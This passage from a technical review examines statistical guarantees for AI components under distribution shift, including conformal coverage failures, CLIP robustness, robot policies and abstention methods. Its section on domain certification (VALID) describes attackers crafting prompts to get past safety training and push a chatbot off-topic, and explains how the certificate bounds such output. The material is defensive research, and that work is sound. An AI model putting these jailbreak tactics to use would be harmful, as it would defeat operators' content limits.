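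| Benchmark | Coverage, matching settings | Coverage, average mismatch | Coverage, worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The worst mismatch is the calibration setting that gave each model its lowest coverage. On MMLU-Pro, one model fell to 44%.

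Changing the temperature can remove the right answer from a prediction set without affecting accuracy. Suppose a question has two options, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. At temperature 2 the split is 67% to 33%, and at 0.5 it is 94% to 6%. If a cutoff calibrated at temperature 2 admitted every answer with a probability above 25%, the prediction set would contain the right answer at temperature 2 but not at 0.5. Accuracy would not change, because the model's first choice is the same at both temperatures.

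The guarantee lets $Q$ vary but keeps the component $h$ fixed. In this failure, the settings changed $h$ while $Q$ stayed equal to $P$, so the distance is zero and a radius on the input distribution can't account for the failure. For the same reason, the earlier argument that scores shift no more than inputs do applies only if the same model and settings produce both sets of scores.

The developers could instead put a radius on the distribution of scores. They could measure how far a known change of settings moves the scores by rerunning the old calibration questions under the new settings. This requires no new right answers, so the shift is much easier to handle than snow. Recalibrating under the new settings also works, as the matching column shows. The danger is a change the developers don't know about, such as when the company hosting the model compresses it to save memory.

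Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two conservative fixes for an operator who knows the 12 possible configurations but not which one is in use. The first calibrates each configuration separately and uses the most permissive cutoff. The second uses the pattern of the model's probabilities to guess which configurations are plausible, then uses the most permissive cutoff among those. It splits the 10% error allowance equally between the guess and the answer, so its cutoffs are set for 5% error and its prediction sets tend to be larger.

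| Benchmark | Set size, matching settings | Set size, most permissive cutoff | Set size, plausible settings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The first repair raised average coverage on MMLU-Pro to 92% and the second raised it to 97%. The increase in set size looks small partly because the sets with matching settings already contained about seven of the ten options. For two of the Qwen models, the second repair returned nearly every option on every question. The increase also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, Gemma 2 2B's sets grew from 3.5 classes with matching settings to 6.0 with the first repair and 10.8 with the second.

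The mismatched sets on MMLU-Pro averaged four options, fewer than the matching ones. An operator who didn't have the correct answers would have seen more decisive output and might have mistaken it for an improvement.

Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations didn't solve the problem. Coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%, because the pooled guarantee applies to the average over a mixture of settings and the deployed model used only one of them. The two conservative repairs work because the possible settings were listed and each one was calibrated, so their guarantees don't cover a setting outside the list or a new version of the model.

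### Pretrained vision models

Image classifiers also lose coverage under shift, as Cauchois and colleagues found on new ImageNet photographs. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested more recent networks and again found coverage below the target, even on that carefully matched set. The larger vision transformers, a type of network often used in later foundation models, lost the least coverage. A training method designed to shrink prediction sets did so on familiar images but didn't improve coverage on shifted ones.

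Fillioux (2024) reports better results for models with broad pretraining in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, which applies three conformal methods to vision and vision-language foundation models. The models suited conformal prediction well, especially those with vision transformers. Adapting a vision-language model with a few labeled examples improved its prediction sets. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), one of the three methods, kept average coverage at the target in several difficult but realistic settings.

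APS returns more answers when an unfamiliar image makes the model less sure, whereas a simple probability cutoff can return fewer. In one version of APS, an answer's score is the total probability of all the answers ranked above it. Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% on a familiar image, and 40%, 35% and 25% on an unfamiliar one. A rule that admits answers above 50% returns one answer for the first image and none for the second. If APS admits scores up to 0.8, it returns one answer for the first image and all three for the second, because the third answer's score is 0.75.

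This doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. In the language-model tests, Lin and colleagues still found pairs of exam subjects on which ordinary conformal prediction with APS missed its target, and Doula and Mühlhäuser saw the same pattern of failures after changes of settings. For the robot, APS might help with a blurred winter image, but not with ice that looks exactly like a puddle.

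The favorable results for vision foundation models are a reason to expect smaller losses under some shifts, but they don't bound the loss at a new site.

### Free-form answers and larger models

These experiments are easy to score because they use multiple-choice questions. The right answer is always among the options, and in the worst case the system can return all of them. A language model that writes a paragraph, or a planner that writes a route, has no complete list of possible answers to return. Lin and colleagues write that their method would need new scores and new measures of success for such output.

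One method for free-form text splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those with low confidence scores. Calibration sets the confidence cutoff so that what remains is factual at a chosen rate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this method with calibration and test data from different distributions. The guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets: biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into a search engine. The models that scored the claims were small (360 million to 4 billion parameters). *Beyond Surface Statistics* also includes free-form questions, but calibrates and tests on the same dataset.

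There is less evidence on larger models. Kotte tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, and most of the transferred thresholds produced error rates above their targets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested models of up to 120 billion. The models read several free-form responses and either tried to pick the one people preferred or abstained. With ten responses to choose from, the largest model agreed with people in 54% to 60% of cases when it had to answer all of them. With calibrated abstention, it answered 64% to 72% of cases and met its target of 81% agreement in at least 95% of repeated trials.

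That result is useful for free-form responses, but each trial randomly split a single dataset into calibration and test halves, so the trials did not test distribution shift. According to the paper, the bounds "may become less tight" under a change of domain. The results on psychology and mathematics show that a conformal guarantee can also fail to hold.

Larger models may well lose less coverage between subjects. The failure after calibration on psychology came partly from a gap in the model's ability between subjects, and Wang and colleagues expect a model that is strong in both subjects to have similar uncertainty in both. This argument doesn't apply to temperature, which rescales the probabilities of strong and weak models alike. None of the tests described here calibrated a leading commercial model in one domain and measured its coverage in another, so the size of any improvement is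 unknown.

The choice of shifts limits the evidence more than model size does. The 272 pairs in Lin and colleagues' experiment come from only 17 subjects, with 16 test subjects for each calibration subject. By the ranking argument, even an exchangeable new subject could be worse than all 16 with probability up to 1 in 17, and users' requests are not random draws from a list of exam subjects. An experimenter also needs correct answers from both sides of a shift, so these tests can include only shifts that somebody has already thought of and labeled.

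## Benchmarks on whether broad pretraining keeps the shift small

An optimistic reply to these results is that a model pretrained on much of the internet was trained on many images of snow, dusk and illuminated advertisements. Even if December's images are missing from the calibration set, they are hardly new to the model, so a modest radius may be enough.

The reply could well be right about snow. Suppose the robot's component is wrong on 5% of snow scenes instead of all of them. With 15% snow, its winter error rate is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 5%, or 1.6%. The Hellinger distance between the winter and calibration mixes of scenes is still 0.32. But if the developers record only whether each answer was right or wrong, the distance between the summer and winter records is about 0.02. This smaller distance depends on the 5% error rate, and image benchmarks since 2020 help to judge when such a rate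 is realistic.

### Effective robustness and CLIP

Most of the evidence comes from variants of ImageNet that keep its classes but change the pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of photographs misclassified by ResNet-50, an older standard network.

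More accurate models tend to do better on all of these, which makes robustness hard to isolate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above that curve:

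$$E(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A model's effective robustness is how much more accurate it is on shifted data than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the original test. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model with 75% that gets 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness didn't improve it on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million Google images lost 0.2.

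In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, after the axes were rescaled, a straight line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation. Such a line is hard to use in place of a radius to predict deployment accuracy from calibration accuracy, because each shift has its own line and drawing it takes labeled images from the shifted set. Before winter, the developers can guess that the component that is more accurate in summer will also be more accurate in December, but not how far either component's accuracy will fall.

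For some shifts, no line reliably predicts a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 95% down to about 50%, the level of guessing. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse when the training labels are noisy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for predicting accuracy from unlabeled images fail when groups in the data carry strong spurious correlations.

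In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP was far more accurate on shifted test sets than ImageNet-trained networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. CLIP learned to match 400 million web images to their captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits best. It lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for ordinary networks. A small version with 63% accuracy on ImageNet got 56% on ImageNetV2, 44% on ObjectNet, 42% on sketches and 31% on ImageNet-A. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that networks trained only on ImageNet typically lose more than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets.

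*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports two results that should worry the robot's developers. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points but brought no average gain on the shifted sets. Tuning the robot's component on summer images could likewise improve the calibration figure without improving December's. CLIP also got only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that much simpler models classify almost perfectly. The paper calls it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset will make all data familiar.

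### Removing images from pretraining

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its captions, training objective and training images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels of the same photographs. Both stayed close to the usual line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under distribution shift, so the captions had added no robustness.

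Another experiment removed the language from a collection of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. One network learned from the images alone and then from class labels found by simple word matching. It averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. Prompts and training objectives also made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images, which left the choice of images as the main cause of the robustness.

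Varied pretraining data could improve a model's accuracy on new kinds of picture either by teaching it features that work on them or because the data already contains the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies of the test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in it. A CLIP model trained on the collection classified up to 69% of these sketches correctly, compared with 35% of the sketches that had no similar image there.

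The next experiment removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any image in ImageNet's training set did. This eliminated 8.3 million of 201 million images, but accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

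But this removal left many other drawings in place. Removing the nearest matches to a test sketch of a dog, for example, could leave sketches of cats. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed the whole style. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. At least 11 million renditions had survived an earlier pruning against all the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three collections of 57 million images and tested it on sets cleaned in the same way.

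| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The drop in accuracy relative to training on ordinary web data was about the same at every dataset size from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. Some learning from photographs does carry over to renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

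Exposure during pretraining therefore matters a great deal. A 5% error rate on snow is believable if pretraining included many images of snowy sidewalks. But if it lacked a whole kind of scene, other web data may not make up for the gap, and customers of a closed model can't check what the training data included. Even exposure may not be enough. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and simulated weather to photographs, although such flaws are common on the web.

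### Distortions absent from the web

Researchers still test new multimodal models on the kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C, for example in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026). A web-trained model may score well on these tests because it saw similar images in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on LAION were "likely exposed to all realistic corruptions", so they had to invent unrealistic corruptions to test the models on something new.

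The six distortions include rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs of similar color, cutting it into bent vertical lines, and covering it with stickers. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat. The table shows one large CLIP-based model's results, averaged over five distortion intensities, before and after further training on the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy | After training on the distortions |
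|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of small photographs | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues picked distortions that models found difficult and raised the intensity until either people or a standard network could only guess, so these numbers don't estimate how often a camera in the street will fail. In a laboratory test with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, even though the models had probably never seen such pictures. The newest general-purpose models in the study were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and current ones may well do better.

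The spread between distortions matters more for a radius than the average does. Stickered and checkered pictures are both easy to tell from clean photographs, so both sets are at a Hellinger distance close to 1 from the clean set. Yet the model's accuracy, which is 99.8% on clean pictures, is 88.2% on checkered ones and 24.6% on stickered ones. Between the distributions of right and wrong answers, the distance from clean performance is 0.22 for checkered pictures and 0.68 for stickered ones. A developer could not have predicted the accuracy on stickered pictures from the accuracy on clean or checkered ones.

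### New scenes, objects and instructions

Broad pretraining also has some good results in robot policies built on vision-language models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the policy π0 succeeded about 72% of the time on four household tasks with a real robot. It lost about 5 points when objects moved to new positions and about 14 when the objects were also new. ACT, a policy without large-scale pretraining, lost more than 42 points. But two other pretrained policies succeeded only about 13% of the time even in the familiar setting, and lost roughly half of that when conditions changed.

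*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes a popular set of simulated tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera position and the robot's starting position. Small changes caused large drops in performance for the policies of the time. A newer policy, *APT* (2026), succeeds on 96.1% of the original tasks, 93.6% with changed lighting and 92.3% with changed backgrounds, but only 63.1% when the robot starts in a different position. *Leap-VLA* (2026) does worst with changed lighting (53.5%) and changed backgrounds (55.6%). A developer therefore can't assume that changed lighting is a small shift for pretrained policies in general.

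Results on changed instructions can overstate how well a policy understands language. Rewording instructions lowered the policies' scores in *LIBERO-Plus* by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested, but the paper's analysis gives reason to doubt that they understood language well. A small drop may also mean that a policy ignores its instructions. This is probably why ACT lost less than one point in *Colosseum V2* (2026) when instructions were paraphrased. The more capable π0.5, which does respond to instructions, lost 19 points on one-armed tasks and 24 on two-armed ones. *Leap-VLA* tends to go back to the task it was trained on when the instruction asks for a different one. A delivery robot with the same fault might answer "Has the light turned green?" by reporting that the path is clear.

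Changes can also interact. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which models handled each change alone but failed when several occurred together, as the robot in Tallinn may have done. Good results on seven kinds of change put no limit on how large the loss could be from an eighth kind, or from two kinds at once.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a log of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one period, user group or place. Each model then answered prompts from a different period, group or place, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a copy fine-tuned on data from that new setting.

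Over 192 such pairings, the model fine-tuned on mismatched data lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A small but consistent difference in quality could produce this loss rate, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%. But both models had the same pretraining. If pretraining had made the new prompts effectively familiar, the choice of fine-tuning data should have mattered much less.

### Whether robustness grows with capacity

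Larger models usually do better under shift, partly because they do better at everything. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a stronger claim, that the largest shift a model can safely tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each task is a linear regression with $d$ coefficients, and the distribution of tasks may move by up to $\rho$ in Wasserstein distance. Their bound on the worst-case loss is

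$$L_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+\frac{\rho^2}{2\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without any shift, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$, the width of each attention head, stands for capacity.

The proof assumes the role of $m$ rather than deriving it. It begins with a lemma stating that the fully trained model performs ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear formula. The lemma's solution does not contain $m$, so two such models of different widths would make the same predictions and tolerate the same shifts. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ enters later, through what Zhang and colleagues call "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". They checked key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which verifies that conclusions follow from the assumptions entered, but not that the assumptions describe a real model.

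The term with $\rho^2$ doesn't contain $m$ either. With 16 examples and a tolerated increase in loss of 0.1, that term alone limits the certified radius to about 0.89, however large the model is. The certified radius can therefore grow with $\sqrt m$ only while this term is small.

The theorem covers a single layer of linear attention, with normally distributed inputs and tasks and a known center for the ball. Commercial models have many layers and usually use nonlinear attention. Zhang and colleagues say that the ridge-regression lemma is the main point of failure for such models. They also tested 21 pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels on some examples in the prompt. They defined the "safe radius" as the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%.

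In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.60 and the 7-billion one 0.57, both above 0.5, the top of the experiment's intended range. A model that learned the task from examples with 60% wrong labels should mostly answer wrongly, so an accuracy of 70% suggests that it was relying on its earlier training. This may be useful, but it differs from the robustness in the theorem. Larger models may still tolerate larger shifts, but the user would still have to supply the radius.

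### Distance from the calibration distribution

The radius is a distance from the calibration distribution $P$, but the optimistic argument is about how far deployment inputs are from the pretraining data. Snow has probability zero under $P$ however many snowy sidewalks the model saw in pretraining. Pretraining may greatly lower the component's real error rate in December, but we can't measure that from the summer images.

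To center the ball on the pretraining distribution instead, the developers would need the component's error rate there on the robot's own task, and nobody has labeled the pretraining images for whether the sidewalk is clear. The distance would also be very large. Suppose one web image in 10,000 shows a sidewalk from a robot's height. All of the robot's images do, so the Hellinger distance is at least $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.0001}}$, or about 0.995. For a component with 1% error, the bound becomes vacuous at a distance of 0.949. The distance would be this large even if every image the robot takes were familiar to the model.

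Pretraining can lower the certified error if the developers test the component on new kinds of scenes. Suppose they add labeled snow images until snow makes up 10% of the calibration set, and the component is wrong on 5% of the snow images. The calibration error rises to 1.4%, but the distance to the winter mixture falls from 0.32 to 0.15, and the certified winter error falls from 27% to 11%. If the component failed on all the snow images, the certified error would be 28%.

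## Guarantees that assume no input distribution

Some guarantees hold for every input, and therefore for every distribution of inputs, however far it is from the calibration data. Nobody has to specify that distance for the guarantee to hold. By contrast, adding snow images to the calibration set brings it closer to winter inputs, but someone still has to specify how far away those inputs will be.

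Without assuming an input distribution, nobody can prove a useful limit on wrong answers alone, since the component may fail on every new input. Existing proofs therefore limit something else, such as the topic of the answers, or apply to systems that can refuse to answer or that regularly receive correct answers during use.

### Limiting the topic of an answer

A company that builds a medical chatbot on a general-purpose language model doesn't want it to explain tax fraud, whatever the user types. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call a system domain-certified if a proven limit on the probability of off-topic output holds for every possible prompt, including those an attacker designs to get around safety training.

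Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. A large model $L$ writes the responses. A small guide model $G$, which the developers train from scratch on nothing but text about the permitted topic, helps decide which responses to return. It works as follows:

1. $L$ writes a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The system computes the probability $L(y|x)$ that the large model gave to this response, and the probability $G(y)$ that the guide gives to it without seeing the prompt.
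3. If $L(y|x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, where the developers choose $k$, the system returns the response.
4. Otherwise $L$ tries again. After $T$ failed attempts the system declines to answer.

Write $M$ for the whole system. A response that passes the check had a probability of at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ on each attempt, and there are at most $T$ attempts, so

$$M(y|x)\ \le\ T\cdot 2^{kN}\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt } x .$$

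The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't raise the limit by changing it.

Suppose the large model gives each token of two ten-token responses a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token of the medical response 0.05 and each token of the tax-fraud response 0.01. With $k=2$, the large model's probability may be up to 4 times the guide's per token. The ratio is 2 for the medical response, which passes, and 10 for the tax-fraud response, which fails. With one attempt, the limit for the tax-fraud response is $(4\times0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$.

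An attacker who tells the model to repeat the forbidden sentence word for word raises $L(y|x)$, so the check rejects the response. To pass the check, the attacker needs a prompt under which the large model is very unlikely to write the sentence.

Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic response a year, or one in about 315 million requests. They suggest a limit of roughly one in a billion.

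But the certificate limits each forbidden response separately. A thousand wordings of the same tax advice, each with a limit of one in a billion, could together have a probability of one in a million, or about 315 responses a year. The limits for all forbidden responses of length $N$ add up to $T\cdot2^{kN}$ times the probability that the guide writes one of them. In the ten-token example, a total of one in a billion would require the guide to write forbidden text less than once in $10^{15}$ attempts, which nobody can check by sampling. Emde and colleagues say that the full sum is intractable and instead use the largest limit in a finite sample of off-topic responses.

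The tests of VALID covered Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. The large models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and the guides had 34 to 184 million. With $k$ set to reject 10% of on-topic responses, 95% of the sampled off-topic responses had a limit below $10^{-10}$ in all three tests.

For the medical system, the off-topic sample came from a general question-answering dataset. Emde and colleagues removed its medical categories and answers that might also suit a medical question, such as "10 million people every year". The sample therefore provides little evidence about borderline cases.

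Tighter limits also block more good answers. The unrestricted medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ on every sampled off-topic response and to 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$. An item passed only if the model chose correctly and the check accepted the reference answer. The limit in the once-a-year example falls between these two, closer to the stricter one.

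VALID doesn't check whether an answer is true. The guide model doesn't take the question as input, so a tax chatbot that can answer "once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues also expect the guide to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings. For the delivery robot, "clear" and "not clear" are both on topic, so VALID can't be used to check whether there is a hole in the sidewalk. A component with only two permitted outputs doesn't need a guide model, since a filter can block everything else. VALID is more useful for free text, where nobody can list the permitted answers.

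### Refusing what the training data cannot settle

A different approach limits wrong answers and lets the number of refusals grow. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner labeled examples from $P$ and unlabeled inputs from any deployment distribution $Q$. They assume that each input's right answer stays the same, and that some rule in a known class gives every right answer.

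Suppose a path is passable up to some maximum slope that the developers don't know. In the calibration data, every slope up to 4° was passable and every slope of 9° or more was impassable. Any maximum between 4° and 9° fits the data, so the developers can't tell from the data whether a 7° slope is passable.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule that fits the calibration data, such as a maximum slope of 6°. It searches for another rule that also fits the data but disagrees with the first on as many deployment inputs as possible. A maximum just above 4° disagrees on slopes from 4° to 6°, so the system refuses those slopes. In the next round, a maximum just below 9° disagrees on slopes from 6° to 9°, so the system refuses those too. The search stops when every rule that fits the data disagrees with the first on at most a chosen share of the deployment inputs, counting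 only disagreements on inputs the system still answers.

The true rule fits the data, so it too can disagree with the chosen rule on no more than that share when the search stops. This limits the wrong answers for any $Q$, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm. In the earlier example with odd and even points, if the class contains rules giving either answer on the even points, Rejectron refuses to answer on any of those points and so makes no errors there.

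With $n$ labeled and $n$ unlabeled examples, the guarantee at 95% confidence is

$$\text{wrong answers under } Q\le 2r,\qquad \text{refusals under } P\le r,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{46}{n},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules. For rules that split an embedding space of 384 coordinates with a flat boundary, $v$ is 385. A million examples of each kind then give $r\approx0.21$, so the limits are 42% wrong answers and 21% refusals. To get them down to 2% and 1%, the developers would need about 650 million of each. Better algorithms can help only so much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method beats a rate of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

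The 2% is a share of all inputs, including those the system refuses. If it answered only 4% of December's scenes, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

It is also a strong assumption that a flat boundary in an embedding space gives every right answer. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases under both distributions, no method can guarantee that wrong answers under $Q$ and refusals under $P$ are both below about 3.5%. A richer class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it has a larger VC dimension and needs more data. The theorem doesn't allow the right answer for the same image to change, as it does when a dark shine on the pavement is water in July and ice in December.

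Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class for any set of labels. For large networks, training finds a good fit but doesn't guarantee the best one. Even for flat boundaries, the first complete algorithms that scale reasonably with the number of coordinates came four years later, in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024).

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lowercase letters. Half of the test set consisted of thousands of copies of a few images that the classifier had got wrong, each copy with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an established abstention method that decides on each image separately, was wrong on 77% of the test images it answered. With a suitable threshold, the simplified Rejectron made few errors and refused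 few ordinary letters, because it could detect the suspicious clusters in the test set.

To detect such clusters, the system needs a batch of deployment inputs before it answers. An operator who reviews a day's images at night has such a batch, but a robot at a curb has only earlier images. If the developers use October's images to choose which inputs the system refuses, the guarantee covers new images from October's distribution.

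### Testing a whole batch of inputs

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. The learner tests a batch of unlabeled deployment inputs and returns a classifier only if the batch passes. The classifier's error on the deployment distribution is then below a chosen limit with high probability, whatever that distribution is.

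One version of the test compares moments, which are averages of the coordinates and of their products. If all moments of the calibration and deployment inputs match closely up to some degree, any polynomial up to that degree has nearly the same average on both. Suppose the true rule lies between two such polynomials whose squared difference has a small average on the calibration inputs. The squared difference is also a polynomial, so if the moments match up to a high enough degree, its average is small on the deployment inputs too. A polynomial fitted to the calibration answers then stays accurate in deployment.

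An embedding with 384 coordinates has about 74,000 moments up to degree two and about 930 million up to degree four. Klivans and colleagues give algorithms for flat boundaries, decision trees and a few other simple classes, with running times that depend strongly on the class and the target error. They prove that for some classes, including convex sets, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of coordinates.

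These results assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they do assume that the calibration inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. The test replaces Ben-David and colleagues' assumption that calibration and deployment inputs are similar, but the guarantee still depends on their assumption that a single rule is accurate on both. If no rule in the class is perfect on both, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the smallest total of calibration and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves. No algorithm can avoid this dependence, and measuring $\lambda$ requires labeled deployment data.

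The requirement that the learner accept applies only when the calibration and deployment inputs have the same distribution. A new camera that produces slightly warmer colors would change the average of every coordinate, so the test could reject all of its images even if the component handled them perfectly.

A later paper, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, under conditions on the training inputs. Foundation models have dozens of layers, and none of these theorems comes close to covering a whole model. Developers could apply the theorems to a simple classifier on top of a frozen model's embeddings, but they would have to assume that a simple rule on those embeddings gives the right answers.

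### Actions and language-model decisions

A robot acts many times in a row, and one bad action can lead it into unfamiliar situations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment. In the new environment, it has recordings of only the situations the same expert encountered, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

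One imitation-learning algorithm picks a main policy and a small set of alternatives, all of which fit the expert's recorded actions. The robot follows the main policy and stops as soon as any alternative would act differently. Up to that point, its expected cost in the new environment exceeds the expert's by at most a chosen amount. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total cost of a task stays bounded.

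The theorem limits how often the robot stops in the training environment, but not in the new one. It also ignores whatever happens after the robot stops, so it doesn't distinguish a delivery robot that halts in the middle of a road from one that halts at the curb. Anyone relying on the theorem has to show separately that stopping is safe, or that a remote operator will respond in time when the robot asks for help.

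In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply abstention to language models that choose from a list of options, such as which team should handle a support ticket. A small model estimates the risk that each decision is wrong, and the system answers only if the risk is below a threshold. To certify a threshold, they test candidate thresholds on held-out cases, from strict to permissive. A candidate passes if the upper 90% confidence limit on the error rate among answered cases is below the target. Even with no errors, certifying a 10% target requires at least 22 answered cases, and a 1% target requires at least 230.

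This guarantee covers known conditions in which calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable. For unseen shifts, Saeed and colleagues write that "no such guarantee is possible". In these cases, they use the more cautious of two thresholds and measure how often it fails.

The tests used small models, mostly Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The shifts included 77 kinds of banking request, changes in how common each answer was, and lists that omitted the right option. With a 10% error target, the system exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. A score based only on the model's highest probability, with the same certification, exceeded it in 5 to 15 tests, and conformal prediction sets exceeded it in 9 to 14. Under exchangeability, a certified threshold may fail up to 10% of the time, so the system's failure rate of 11% to 19% on unfamiliar shifts is fairly good. But the 27 tests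 repeat a small number of shifts with different random seeds, and results on a new kind of shift could be much worse.

### Correcting the error rate during use

If right answers arrive during use, the system can adjust itself without anyone knowing how the inputs have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from ordinary conformal prediction with a target error rate $\alpha$, but use a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes each round:

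$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

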